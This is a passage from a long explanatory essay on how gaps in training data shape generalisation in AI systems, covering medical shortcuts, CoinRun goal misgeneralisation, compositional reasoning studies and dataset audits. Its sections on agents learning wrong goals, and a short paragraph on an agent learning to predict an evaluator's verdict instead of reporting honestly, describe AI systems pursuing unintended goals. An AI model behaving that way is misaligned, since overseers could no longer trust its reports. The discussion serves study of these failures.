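It is less clear how many current medical models still rely on shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, published in 2025, treats shortcuts as a current problem that affects other diseases and many network designs, but it does not measure how common they are. It also warns that adding data does not necessarily help.

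*Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AUC of a COVID-19 classifier fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. The second set ran almost a year longer, so the drop could be due to a shortcut or to changes in the patients or the disease. Even the 0.76 is modest compared with the 97% to 99% accuracy that Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues obtained with ill and healthy patients from different collections. AUC and accuracy are different measures, but the contrast suggests that using separate sources made the early task much too easy.

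### The agent that ran past the coin

A missing combination can also give a system the wrong goal. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and learns from the rewards it receives. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a simple video game, CoinRun, to test how well agents handle levels they were not trained on. The character starts at the far left, must get past obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right.

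Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 game levels with a coin at the end, then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. In training, running to the end had always earned the same reward as getting the coin, because the coin was never anywhere else.

The agent stayed competent because obstacles that differed from level to level had forced it to learn to jump and dodge in general. Nothing similar forced it to learn what the coin was for. Running right is probably also easier to learn than looking for a coin, since the agent can do it whether or not a coin is in view.

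When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin much less often, and a larger share of such levels helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept heading for the usual corner unless the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training.

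Even an agent that ignores coins will run into some of them. An agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level did slightly better than this baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) puts the advantage at 3.63% in its own version of the experiment, and suggests that the agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. A small advantage is therefore weak evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin.

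Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence. If an agent earns little reward in a new setting, they ask whether its path τ satisfies

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

Here p<sub>agt</sub> is the probability of that path averaged over agents with different possible goals, and p<sub>dev</sub> is its probability averaged over simple devices that react to their surroundings without a goal. In a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99% probability that a program heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and a 7% probability for a program that had lost its way. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

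It is also hard to tell exactly which wrong goal an agent has learned. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable, the CoinRun agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward produced its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The part that chooses actions had learned a different shortcut from the same levels.

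### Later work on learned goals

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, with either one target or two in turn. They then gave each agent a choice between pairs of objects to look for patterns in what the agents had learned to pursue. The agents' preferences were mostly consistent. Scores based on some of an agent's choices correctly predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of the other pairs.

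Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour. But in one of the earlier maze experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature has more influence seems to depend on the details of the objects and the training, so predicting an agent's goal from a general rule about shape or colour would be risky.

Brown and Young also found that preferences the agent learned from the first target persisted after training on the second. If both targets were red, for example, the agent learned to value the second target's shape much less than it otherwise would have. As in the model with two weights, this may be because once the agent can get most of the reward by using one feature, little error remains for training to correct by using another.

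Language models can carry unwanted associations from their training text into new tasks. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent built on a language model reliably fetched a key when it needed one to open a door, but keys that served no purpose also influenced its behaviour. The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which is plausible but untested.

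Training in new situations can help even without rewards. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved, without reward information for those levels, and went for the coin. This is encouraging because builders can often collect unlabelled examples from where the system will be used more easily than labelled ones.

The missing combination is harder to supply when the goal is honesty. Suppose people train an agent to report whether code is correct and reward it when an evaluator agrees. If the evaluator is right about every training example, telling the truth and predicting the evaluator's verdict earn the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that the agent may then learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest. The proof doesn't show how often this happens. To separate the two goals, a builder needs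 examples that the evaluator gets wrong, along with someone who knows the right answer.

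## What changes when a model is trained on most of the web

Large language models learn from trillions of words, and those that also handle images learn from billions of them. Nobody can list everything that such a collection lacks. Some material is scarce on the web, such as pages in less widely used languages. Still, the collection covers so many kinds of case that breadth alone might seem to solve most of the problem of missing data.

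Even most of the web does not include every case a model may have to handle. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>20</sup> different five-word strings, but a collection of 10 trillion words contains at most 10<sup>13</sup> of them. Most of the missing strings are nonsense, but many are ordinary phrases that nobody has written.

When a model succeeds on a case that looks new, it may be using recall, combination or new information. It uses recall if the case or a close paraphrase was in its training data, which is probably what happens when a chatbot names the capital of France. It uses combination if the case is new but it has learned each part, which is probably what happens when it writes a limerick about French pension law. It uses new information if the answer depends on something absent from the training data that it got from elsewhere, such as the rules of a board game invented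 yesterday.

### Letter puzzles with a known training set

Companies rarely publish the training data of large models, so outsiders can seldom rule out that a model is recalling its training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small models from scratch. Zhao, Tan and colleagues did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) to study chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

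The main puzzles use two operations on strings of letters. "Shift" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Move" takes the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string as well as the answer.

| Operations in the test | Steps and answer all correct |
|---|---|
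| The same pairs as in training | 100% |
| A new pair of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| A pair with one unfamiliar operation | 0% |
| A pair with only unfamiliar operations | 0% |

The two zeros are weak evidence because no training example showed what the unfamiliar operation does, so a person with the same examples could not have solved those puzzles either.

The 0.01% result is more informative. In one test, the model was trained on shift-shift, shift-move and move-shift, then tested on move-move. It wrote the intermediate step correctly every time but almost always got the answer wrong. In the training examples, whenever the first step was a move, the second was a shift, so "do whatever the task names second" and "after a move, always shift" fitted them equally well. The model seems to have learned something like the second rule. Zhao and colleagues likewise conclude that it followed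 the most similar pair it had learned.

A correct answer can also hide the same fault. Shift and move give the same result in either order, so models that had learned only one order always got the right answer for the other, even though they wrote the wrong intermediate step every time.

The models generally learned a new pair quickly once about 15 in every 100,000 fine-tuning examples showed it. But they also failed when only the length of the string changed. After training on four-letter strings, they could not handle strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. The pattern was similar in models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights, and in two larger pretrained models that the researchers fine-tuned on the puzzles.

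Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. If no single loss can exceed B, then with high probability

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + \text{a sampling term}$$

Here R<sub>test</sub> is the expected loss in use, and R̂<sub>train</sub> is the average loss on the training set. Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of cases. If every test case is a new combination, the training distribution gives the test cases a probability of 0 and the test distribution gives them 1, so Δ is 1. The theorem's upper bound on the loss is then larger than 2B, which is twice the largest possible loss. This bound allows for failure on new combinations but does not predict it, so the evidence for such failure has to come from the experiments.

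### Longer chains of familiar steps

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (November 2026) got much better results with written steps in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model with about 4 billion weights. Each task applies a chain of operations to a string of six symbols. There are five operations in all, including reversing the string and removing duplicates. At each step, the model writes the current string and the operations still to do.

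| Training | 3-step test | 5-step test | 7-step test | 9-step test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-step chains, steps written out | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3-step chains, answer only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Single steps only, written out | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |

Five operations can form almost 2 million different nine-step chains. The fine-tuning data had about 1,660 examples, all with three steps, so the model cannot have recalled the longer chains from that data.

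Liang and colleagues also trained the model with one operation shown only on its own, never in a multi-step chain. Accuracy on nine-step chains was still between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation. If the test chains use the five operations at random, only about 13% of nine-step chains leave out any given operation, so the model must have handled many combinations that were missing from its fine-tuning data.

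Written steps help because they divide a new problem into familiar ones. If ε<sub>i</sub> is the chance that the model makes its first mistake at step i of a chain with T steps, then

$$P(\text{wrong answer}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{T} \varepsilon_i$$

If each of nine steps has a 1% chance of error, the answer is wrong at most 9% of the time. Liang and colleagues prove a similar result for language models: the loss on a whole task is at most the sum of the losses on its steps, multiplied by a factor that does not grow with the number of steps. This bound is useful only if the model does well on the kinds of step the task contains, so training has to cover those steps, which is far easier than covering every chain of steps.

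Individual steps were harder in longer chains. If errors at different steps are independent, 99.3% accuracy on three-step chains means about 99.8% per step, and 79.3% on nine-step chains means about 97.5%. One reason may be that a nine-step chain starts with a longer list of remaining operations than any in the training set. Keeping track of that list matters, since average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68% when Liang and colleagues removed the list and the input string from the written steps.

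Several design differences could explain why these models did so much better than those of Zhao and colleagues. With two operations and three training pairs, a wrong rule such as "after a move, always shift" fitted every example. With five operations in many different orders, a rule like that would fail on some training examples and raise the loss. Liang and colleagues' model had also probably seen instructions for reversing lists many times in pretraining. But pretraining is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the pretrained models in the letter-puzzle study struggled too. The variety of combinations in training seems the most likely cause, though neither study varied it while keeping everything else the same.

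### Image generators outside their trained range

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues at Princeton (2026) trained diffusion models on pictures of simple objects. These models make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. The researchers chose exactly which sizes, positions, shapes and colours appeared in training.

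Four shapes and eight colours make 32 pairs. With about 15,000 training pictures in each case, models trained on 8 of the pairs drew 38% of the others correctly, models trained on 16 drew 90% correctly, and models trained on 24 drew them all correctly. The 38% is an average of three runs with very different results, but the trend is clear. Adding more pictures of the same pairs gave no consistent improvement.

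New values were harder than new pairs. Models trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles with radii of up to 24 pixels but failed from 27 onwards. Training on eight times as many pictures from the same range did not noticeably help. For rotation, ten models that differed only in their random seed were equally accurate within the trained range, but their accuracy outside it ranged from 32% to 100%. D'Amour and colleagues had found the same kind of difference between models with equal test scores.

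A gap in one skill can also damage another that the training set covers well. In a model trained on position and shape, asking for a position outside the trained range cut shape accuracy from 100% to 33%, even though the training set included every requested shape. In a separate model trained on position and colour, colour accuracy stayed at 99.9%. Sethi and colleagues then trained one model on size, position, shape and colour together, and the results were almost the same, at 32% for shape and 100% for colour. Size accuracy also fell, from 100% to about 80%. Most of this model's pictures at the new positions contained a malformed object that matched none of the shapes. Shape may have suffered more than colour because it depends on edges being in the right places, while even a malformed object can have the right colour.

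*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more general reason for such failures. Even when the distributions of the parts exactly determine the distribution of a new combination, typical examples of that combination can lie where the training data for each part were thin and a diffusion model's estimates are poor. The paper conjectures that, in some settings of this kind, no technique applied after training can solve the problem efficiently.

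The network's design matters too, as it did for copying numbers. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add up three handwritten digits. A network that processed each digit separately and then combined the results did well on new sets of three. One that processed all three as a single picture did significantly worse. The researchers also added characters that each appeared only once in training. The network that worked digit by digit could handle new sums with two of these characters, provided it had memorised the single example of each, something builders often treat as a fault.

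### Common and rare concepts on the web

Experiments with small models show what can happen, but not how often it happens in models trained on the web. In 2024 Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure this. They counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in large collections of captioned pictures, and compared the counts with how well models trained on those collections handled each concept. Performance rose by roughly the same amount each time a concept became ten times as common:

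$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{number of examples})$$

For example, if a model is right 40% of the time on a concept with 1,000 pictures and 50% on one with 10,000, it would need a million pictures of a concept to reach 70%. On this evidence, much of the models' apparent skill with new tasks came from seeing the relevant concepts often in training. Those models are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it explains why a larger crawl improves performance on rare concepts so slowly.

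Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, studied new combinations of familiar things, such as a penguin in a desert when every penguin in the training set stood on snow. Most of their image-recognition models did badly on these combinations when trained from scratch and needed large-scale pretraining to improve. Models that learned to generate pictures, and then worked backwards from a picture to its contents, could improve without extra data if they had a suitable inductive bias. A very broad training set can therefore partly make up for the lack of that bias, but this takes much more data.

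### Small changes to a simple problem

If a large model has learned a general method for a problem, changing the numbers should make little difference to its accuracy. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* with a family puzzle. Alice has a given number of brothers and sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is his sister too.

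The researchers used only numbers up to seven and asked each version at least 30 times. GPT-4's accuracy was close to 100% on one version and close to 0% on another. The models reliably answered easier questions about the same family, including how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the harder question. They could evidently read the numbers, work out the family relationships and add one, but they could not reliably combine these abilities.

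Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have relied on recall. Anthropic released it in June 2024, a month after the researchers published the puzzle. The model solved the original almost perfectly but did badly on a similar unpublished version that included both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the published puzzle had leaked into its training data. A month is a short time for that to happen, but the data may already have contained similar riddles.

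Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that recall can be mistaken for skill. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model with public weights, started near 0% on the original puzzle. After fine-tuning on examples of that puzzle, it got most versions right almost every time. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but still did badly on the puzzle with both names. Someone who tested it only on the original would have thought it had learned to reason about families.

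Models that write out long chains of reasoning did better on average, but many of their scores still depended on the numbers used in the puzzle. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on a standard set of competition mathematics problems and 59% on a version of the puzzle about friends. The scores of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less, though nobody outside the company can rule out that their training data included similar puzzles. All these models are now well behind the best, so the results are more useful as a caution about interpreting test scores than as a measure of current ability.

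### Getting simple questions right every time

The best current models are very accurate on simple questions, though less consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. To pass a group, a model must answer each variant correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers.

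In practice, the researchers ran each question six times and calculated the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, would all be right. If c of the six are right, the chance is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

A single wrong answer lowers a variant's result from 100% to 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four tries avoid that answer. The group's score is the product of the results for its four variants.

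The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers in a group had to be correct. Each of these models got at least one answer right in every group, so they could all do some version of every task.

If the errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would pass only 61% of the groups (0.97<sup>16</sup>), and one that is right 98% of the time would pass 72%. The actual average was 86%, which means that errors cluster in certain questions, while most groups are completely reliable. Weak spots in the models would produce this pattern, although Kelly and colleagues did not trace the errors to missing training data.

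About 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. One plausible cause is a shortage of suitable training examples, since captions on the web seldom include details such as how many mugs are steaming. Image generators have a related weakness. When Sethi and colleagues asked eight pretrained generators for a given number of red circles, the best drew the right number 58% of the time.

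These scores probably understate how reliable the models are in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. People answered only 91% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had dropped every question that more than one of four people missed. Nobody tested whether a person would get all 16 answers right.

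### The Riemann hypothesis and ARC-AGI-3

The same generation of models has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that sets a precise limit on how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a known estimate.

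The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The day after the announcement, independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checkers had confirmed every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

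Claude cannot have recalled a proof that nobody had found. Combining familiar parts is a better explanation, but it explains a success only if someone specifies the parts beforehand, as Zhao and Liang did in their experiments. Any Lean proof combines familiar parts in a sense, because each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The hard part was finding the right chain of steps among an astronomical number of wrong ones, and it is unclear how much of that was Claude's work and how much was Alpöge's.

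ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of whether a model can use new information. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

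If a game's rules are not in the training data, a model has to learn them by playing. Training can still teach it to explore and what games are usually like. Once the format was public, developers could also build similar games for models to practice on. The rise therefore shows that models can now learn many unfamiliar rules as they play, but not how well they would do at a very different kind of exploration.

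### Practice that creates new training data

Much recent progress comes from practice on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model makes several attempts at a task, a checker marks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. In a simple version, the change in the weights is

$$\Delta w \propto \sum_{i} (r_i - \bar{r})\,\nabla_w \log p_w(a_i)$$

where a<sub>i</sub> is the i-th attempt and r<sub>i</sub> is its mark, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The average mark is r̄, and the last factor is the direction that makes the attempt more probable. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, so the average is 0.25. Each right attempt then gets a weight of 0.75, and each wrong one gets −0.25.

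The successful attempts work as new training examples, and they need not exist on the web. A proof-checker can evaluate a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before, and tests can evaluate a program that nobody has written before. A model can also search when it is used, by making many attempts and keeping one that passes the check. This doesn't change its weights, but a developer can add the result to the next training set.

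Practice also has a coverage problem, because if every attempt at a task fails, every mark equals the average and the weights do not change. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, but a model with no chance learns nothing, however many attempts it makes. Builders can get round this by starting with easier tasks, if those teach something the harder ones need.

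Training on easier tasks does not always prepare a model for harder ones. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to insert and delete items in structures such as lists and search trees. Practice on single operations made the models better at those but did little for tasks with a sequence of operations. Practice on sequences improved both. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern on nine-step tasks, where training on single steps gave 22% accuracy and training on three-step chains gave 79%. The middle of a long task contains situations that single-step examples may never include, and the model also has to learn to pass the result of one step to the next.

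He and colleagues also compared practice with imitation, in which a model trains on worked solutions. Models trained by imitation did well on problems of the sizes in the training set but much worse on larger ones. Models trained by practice lost less accuracy on larger problems, but their accuracy still fell sharply as problems grew when a task had separate branches whose results the model had to merge.

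Practice helps a model most on tasks where answers are easy to check. A computer can check a proof in Lean, but confirming whether a mole in a photograph is cancerous requires a laboratory test. Some visual skills, such as counting, should be easier to practise than they seem. A program that draws seven circles can record seven as the right answer, so it can create and mark any number of counting exercises, though the skill may not carry over to photographs of everyday objects.

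### Marcus's claim about the training distribution

Marcus has argued since his 1998 experiment that neural networks generalise well within the distribution of their training data but tend to break down outside it. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he applies this argument to language models that write out their reasoning. His main evidence is an Apple study of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A version of Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle less than 80% of the time and almost never solved it with eight discs. Giving the models the solution procedure did not help.

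The puzzle takes at least 127 moves with seven discs and 255 with eight. At a constant error rate per move, a model that succeeds 80% of the time with seven discs would succeed about 64% of the time with eight. The actual fall was much steeper, so accumulated occasional slips are not enough to explain it. But the example fits Marcus's claim poorly, because he himself points out that programs for solving the puzzle are freely available on the web. The models' training data very probably included the method, and their difficulty was in carrying it out over many moves.

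Marcus concedes that many people also fail with eight discs, but he argues that a machine should not get credit for sharing human limits, because people built computers to do long, tedious tasks reliably. That is a fair demand of a tool, but it concerns reliability, and a model can be unreliable even on cases that its training set covers well.

shash42, in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, a blog post, objects to treating "inside" and "outside" the distribution as two separate boxes. On this view, generalisation is a matter of degree and depends on how far a case lies from what the model has seen. Models often do well on combinations of familiar kinds of case. The circles that stayed accurate for a few pixels beyond the trained range fit this picture. But distance is hard to define, since one new pair of familiar operations was enough to defeat the models that Zhao and colleagues trained.

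Marcus's claim is also hard to test on a model whose training data are secret. If people count every success as inside the distribution and every failure as outside it, no result could prove him wrong. The controlled studies avoid this problem because the researchers decided beforehand what the training set lacked. In those studies, his claim describes small models well when the examples had little variety or the test used values beyond the trained range. It fits less well with the results of Liang and colleagues, whose model usually solved nine-step chains that were absent from the fine-tuning data. Marcus could correctly reply that the individual steps were familiar. But if familiar steps are enough, the limit is far less restrictive than it sounds, because even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can consist of steps a model knows how to make.

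His claim therefore seems right about where errors are likely, but wrong if people take it as a limit on what these models can achieve. Written steps and practice don't replace missing information, so a model still has to look up an arbitrary fact, such as the name of a tower in Tehran, if its training data never mentioned it.

The blog post also argues that developers can now train a model for almost any kind of task once someone has described it. That would explain why published examples of failure go out of date so quickly, and why fixing one failure is little evidence that the model will handle the next case. Every new combination of needs adds to the tasks someone could describe, so developers cannot prepare for all of them.

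## Finding the gaps before a system is used

Developers can find many of a system's gaps with a few fairly simple checks before anyone relies on it, although they can't test it on every case it will be given. The checks are easiest to follow for a system with a narrow purpose, such as a program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays.

### Listing and counting the expected cases

The first step is to list the cases the program will encounter in use, such as patients of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups, patients with pacemakers, and images from portable machines. Radiographers and nurses know many of the difficult cases. The list should be finished before anyone looks at the data, because a list written afterwards tends to include only cases that are already in the data.

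Such a list will leave out any case nobody thought of, and knowing about a case helps only if someone acts on it, as the Tempe crash showed.

The next step is to count how often each case occurs in the training and test sets. A count of zero reveals a gap before any training, with very little effort. The usual obstacle is missing information. For example, nobody can count the images of dark skin in a collection that does not record skin tone. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review of research on medical AI, therefore begins its audit procedure by checking how complete such records are, how large each group is and where the labels came from.

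Counts of training examples help show what to test, but they do not predict errors well. In experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, removing a group from the training set often made no significant difference, and the network trained on equal numbers of men's and women's brain scans still did worse on men.

### Datasheets for data sets

Counting is much easier if the people who assembled a data set wrote down how they did it. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every data set come with a document like the datasheets manufacturers supply with electronic components. The document would cover why the data set exists, what it contains, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, what it is suitable for, how it is distributed and who maintains it.

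Several of the questions deal directly with gaps: whether the data are a sample of something larger, how representative that sample is, whether any information is missing, and which groups of people the data set identifies. A truthful datasheet for the early COVID-19 collections would have shown that all the images of ill patients came from one source and all the other images from another, which should have worried anyone planning to train a model on them.

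Gebru and colleagues wanted people to answer a datasheet's questions by hand, because thinking about them is part of the benefit. But a datasheet contains only what its writers know and choose to disclose, and nobody knows the contents of a collection of several billion pictures from the web well enough to answer all the questions.

### An audit that looks for shortcuts

Developers from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, created a more automatic check called G-AUDIT. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how it ranks the attributes of a data set by the risk that a model will use them as shortcuts. ICT&health (*New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, 2026) and other outlets reported on it in July 2026.

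For every case, the tool needs an input, such as an image, a label, such as "cancer" or "harmless", and recorded attributes, such as the patient's age, the clinic or the year. It then calculates two numbers for each attribute.

The first is utility, which measures how much an attribute A helps someone guess the label Y without seeing the image. It is based on mutual information:

$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

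H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose half of the images come from a cancer clinic, where 50% show cancer, and half from a general clinic, where 10% do. Overall, 30% show cancer, so the uncertainty is 0.88 bits. Knowing the clinic reduces it to 0.73 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.15 bits. If 30% of the images from each clinic showed cancer, the mutual information would be zero.

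The second number, detectability, measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image alone. The researchers train a separate network for this and always test it on images it did not train on. If the disease changes how the image looks, a network could guess the clinic just by recognising cancer. To prevent this, they train one network on the cancer images and another on the harmless ones.

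An attribute is a likely shortcut if it scores high on both usefulness and detectability. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a cancer clinic whose pictures often include a ruler for measuring tumours, while pictures from a general clinic do not. A model can use the clinic as a shortcut only if it can detect which clinic a picture came from, and the ruler can make that possible.

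Drenkow and colleagues ran the audit on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions. They left out images with missing attributes. A utility of 1 would mean that the diagnosis could be determined from the attribute alone.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
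| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes probably indicate which camera or clinic an image came from, and none of them describes the patient. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, but the networks could still detect the original size.

The tool gave similar results on other kinds of data. In 5,201 passages from medical records, labelled for language that stigmatises patients, the doctor's specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. In the records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature.

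To estimate the possible harm, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the data, made it as useful for predicting the label as a real attribute, and trained a model. They then reversed the link between mark and label in the test set. For the skin images, this lowered the AUC by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because a real shortcut will rarely be as easy for a model to detect or reverse as completely.

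The audit seems well worth running, particularly because it draws attention to cameras and clinics as well as patients. But someone with medical knowledge has to judge each result, because a high score does not prove that an attribute is a shortcut. A patient's need for a ventilator, for example, is a legitimate sign of danger. The utility of zero for skin colour means only that skin colour hardly helps to guess the diagnosis in this collection. That could be true even if the collection had very few images of dark skin, so it does not show that a model will work on dark skin.

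The audit also covers only attributes that someone has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues write that the audit would automatically find shortcuts such as chest drains, which earlier researchers discovered by inspecting images. It can do this only if someone has already recorded which images show a drain.

### How many test cases a group needs

The most direct way to check a trained model for gaps is to measure its errors separately for each group. The main difficulty is that results for small groups are very uncertain, even when the model makes no mistakes on them.

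If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system makes no errors on n test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The limit is therefore about 10% after 30 cases without an error and about 1% after 300.

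In a test of how often the program misses pneumonia, only patients who have pneumonia count towards n. If 10% of patients in a group have it, getting 300 useful cases takes 3,000 patients from that group. The cases must also be independent, because ten X-rays of the same person provide much less information than X-rays of ten people. The UK police software test had the same problem, since its thousands of searches came from only 401 volunteers.

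Dividing the patients by several characteristics at once quickly leaves few in each group. Suppose a test set has 3,000 patients, of whom 10% are ill. If half of the patients are women, a fifth of the women are over 70, and a tenth of those belong to a particular ethnic group, only 30 patients have all three characteristics. About three of them would be ill if the 10% rate also held in this group.

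| Group | Patients | Ill patients | Miss rate still possible if the test finds no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,000 | 300 | 1% |
| Women | 1,500 | 150 | 2% |
| Women over 70 | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Women over 70 in the ethnic group | 30 | 3 | 63% |

(The last figure uses the exact formula because 3/n is a poor approximation for very small groups.) The test provides almost no information about the last group, although the test set as a whole looks large. A builder can fix this by collecting more test cases from small groups, then weighting the results to get the overall error rate.

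Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations. Even if the program were equally accurate on all of them, about two would differ from the rest by chance at the usual 5% significance level. A gap found this way needs confirming on new data before anyone tries to repair it.

### What studies of radiology products report

Published research seldom includes these results. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. The studies had been published by November 2024, and about half had an author with a direct link to the manufacturer.

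Of these studies, 392 gave the number of patients in each group for at least one of age, sex and ethnicity. Only 77, or 14% of all the studies, also gave the product's performance for each of those groups. Only eight did both for ethnicity. Walston and colleagues found no evidence that newer studies were more likely to report performance by group, or that a manufacturer's sponsorship made a difference. Manufacturers may have given regulators results that they never published, so these figures show only what doctors and patients can find out.

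An overall figure leaves a lot of room for poor performance in one group. If S is the overall sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the product finds, and x is a group's share of the ill patients, the group's sensitivity could be as low as

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1-S}{x}$$

A system's sensitivity for a group is at its lowest possible value if every ill patient the system misses belongs to that group. Studies of one chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women averaged 47% of the patients, so the sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of the ill patients, it could be zero even with an overall sensitivity of 86%. These are worst cases, and the true gaps are probably much smaller, but the published figures are not enough to rule out gaps this large.

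Many studies were also too small to measure a gap between the sexes. Walston and colleagues calculated that a tuberculosis test with 90% sensitivity needs about 140 ill patients of each sex for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. If 10% of patients have the disease, a study needs about 2,800 patients in total. One study with that disease rate had 1,232 patients. By this standard, 14 of 21 tuberculosis data sets were too small. Even in a data set that just met this standard, the margin of error on the difference between the sexes would be about 7 points.

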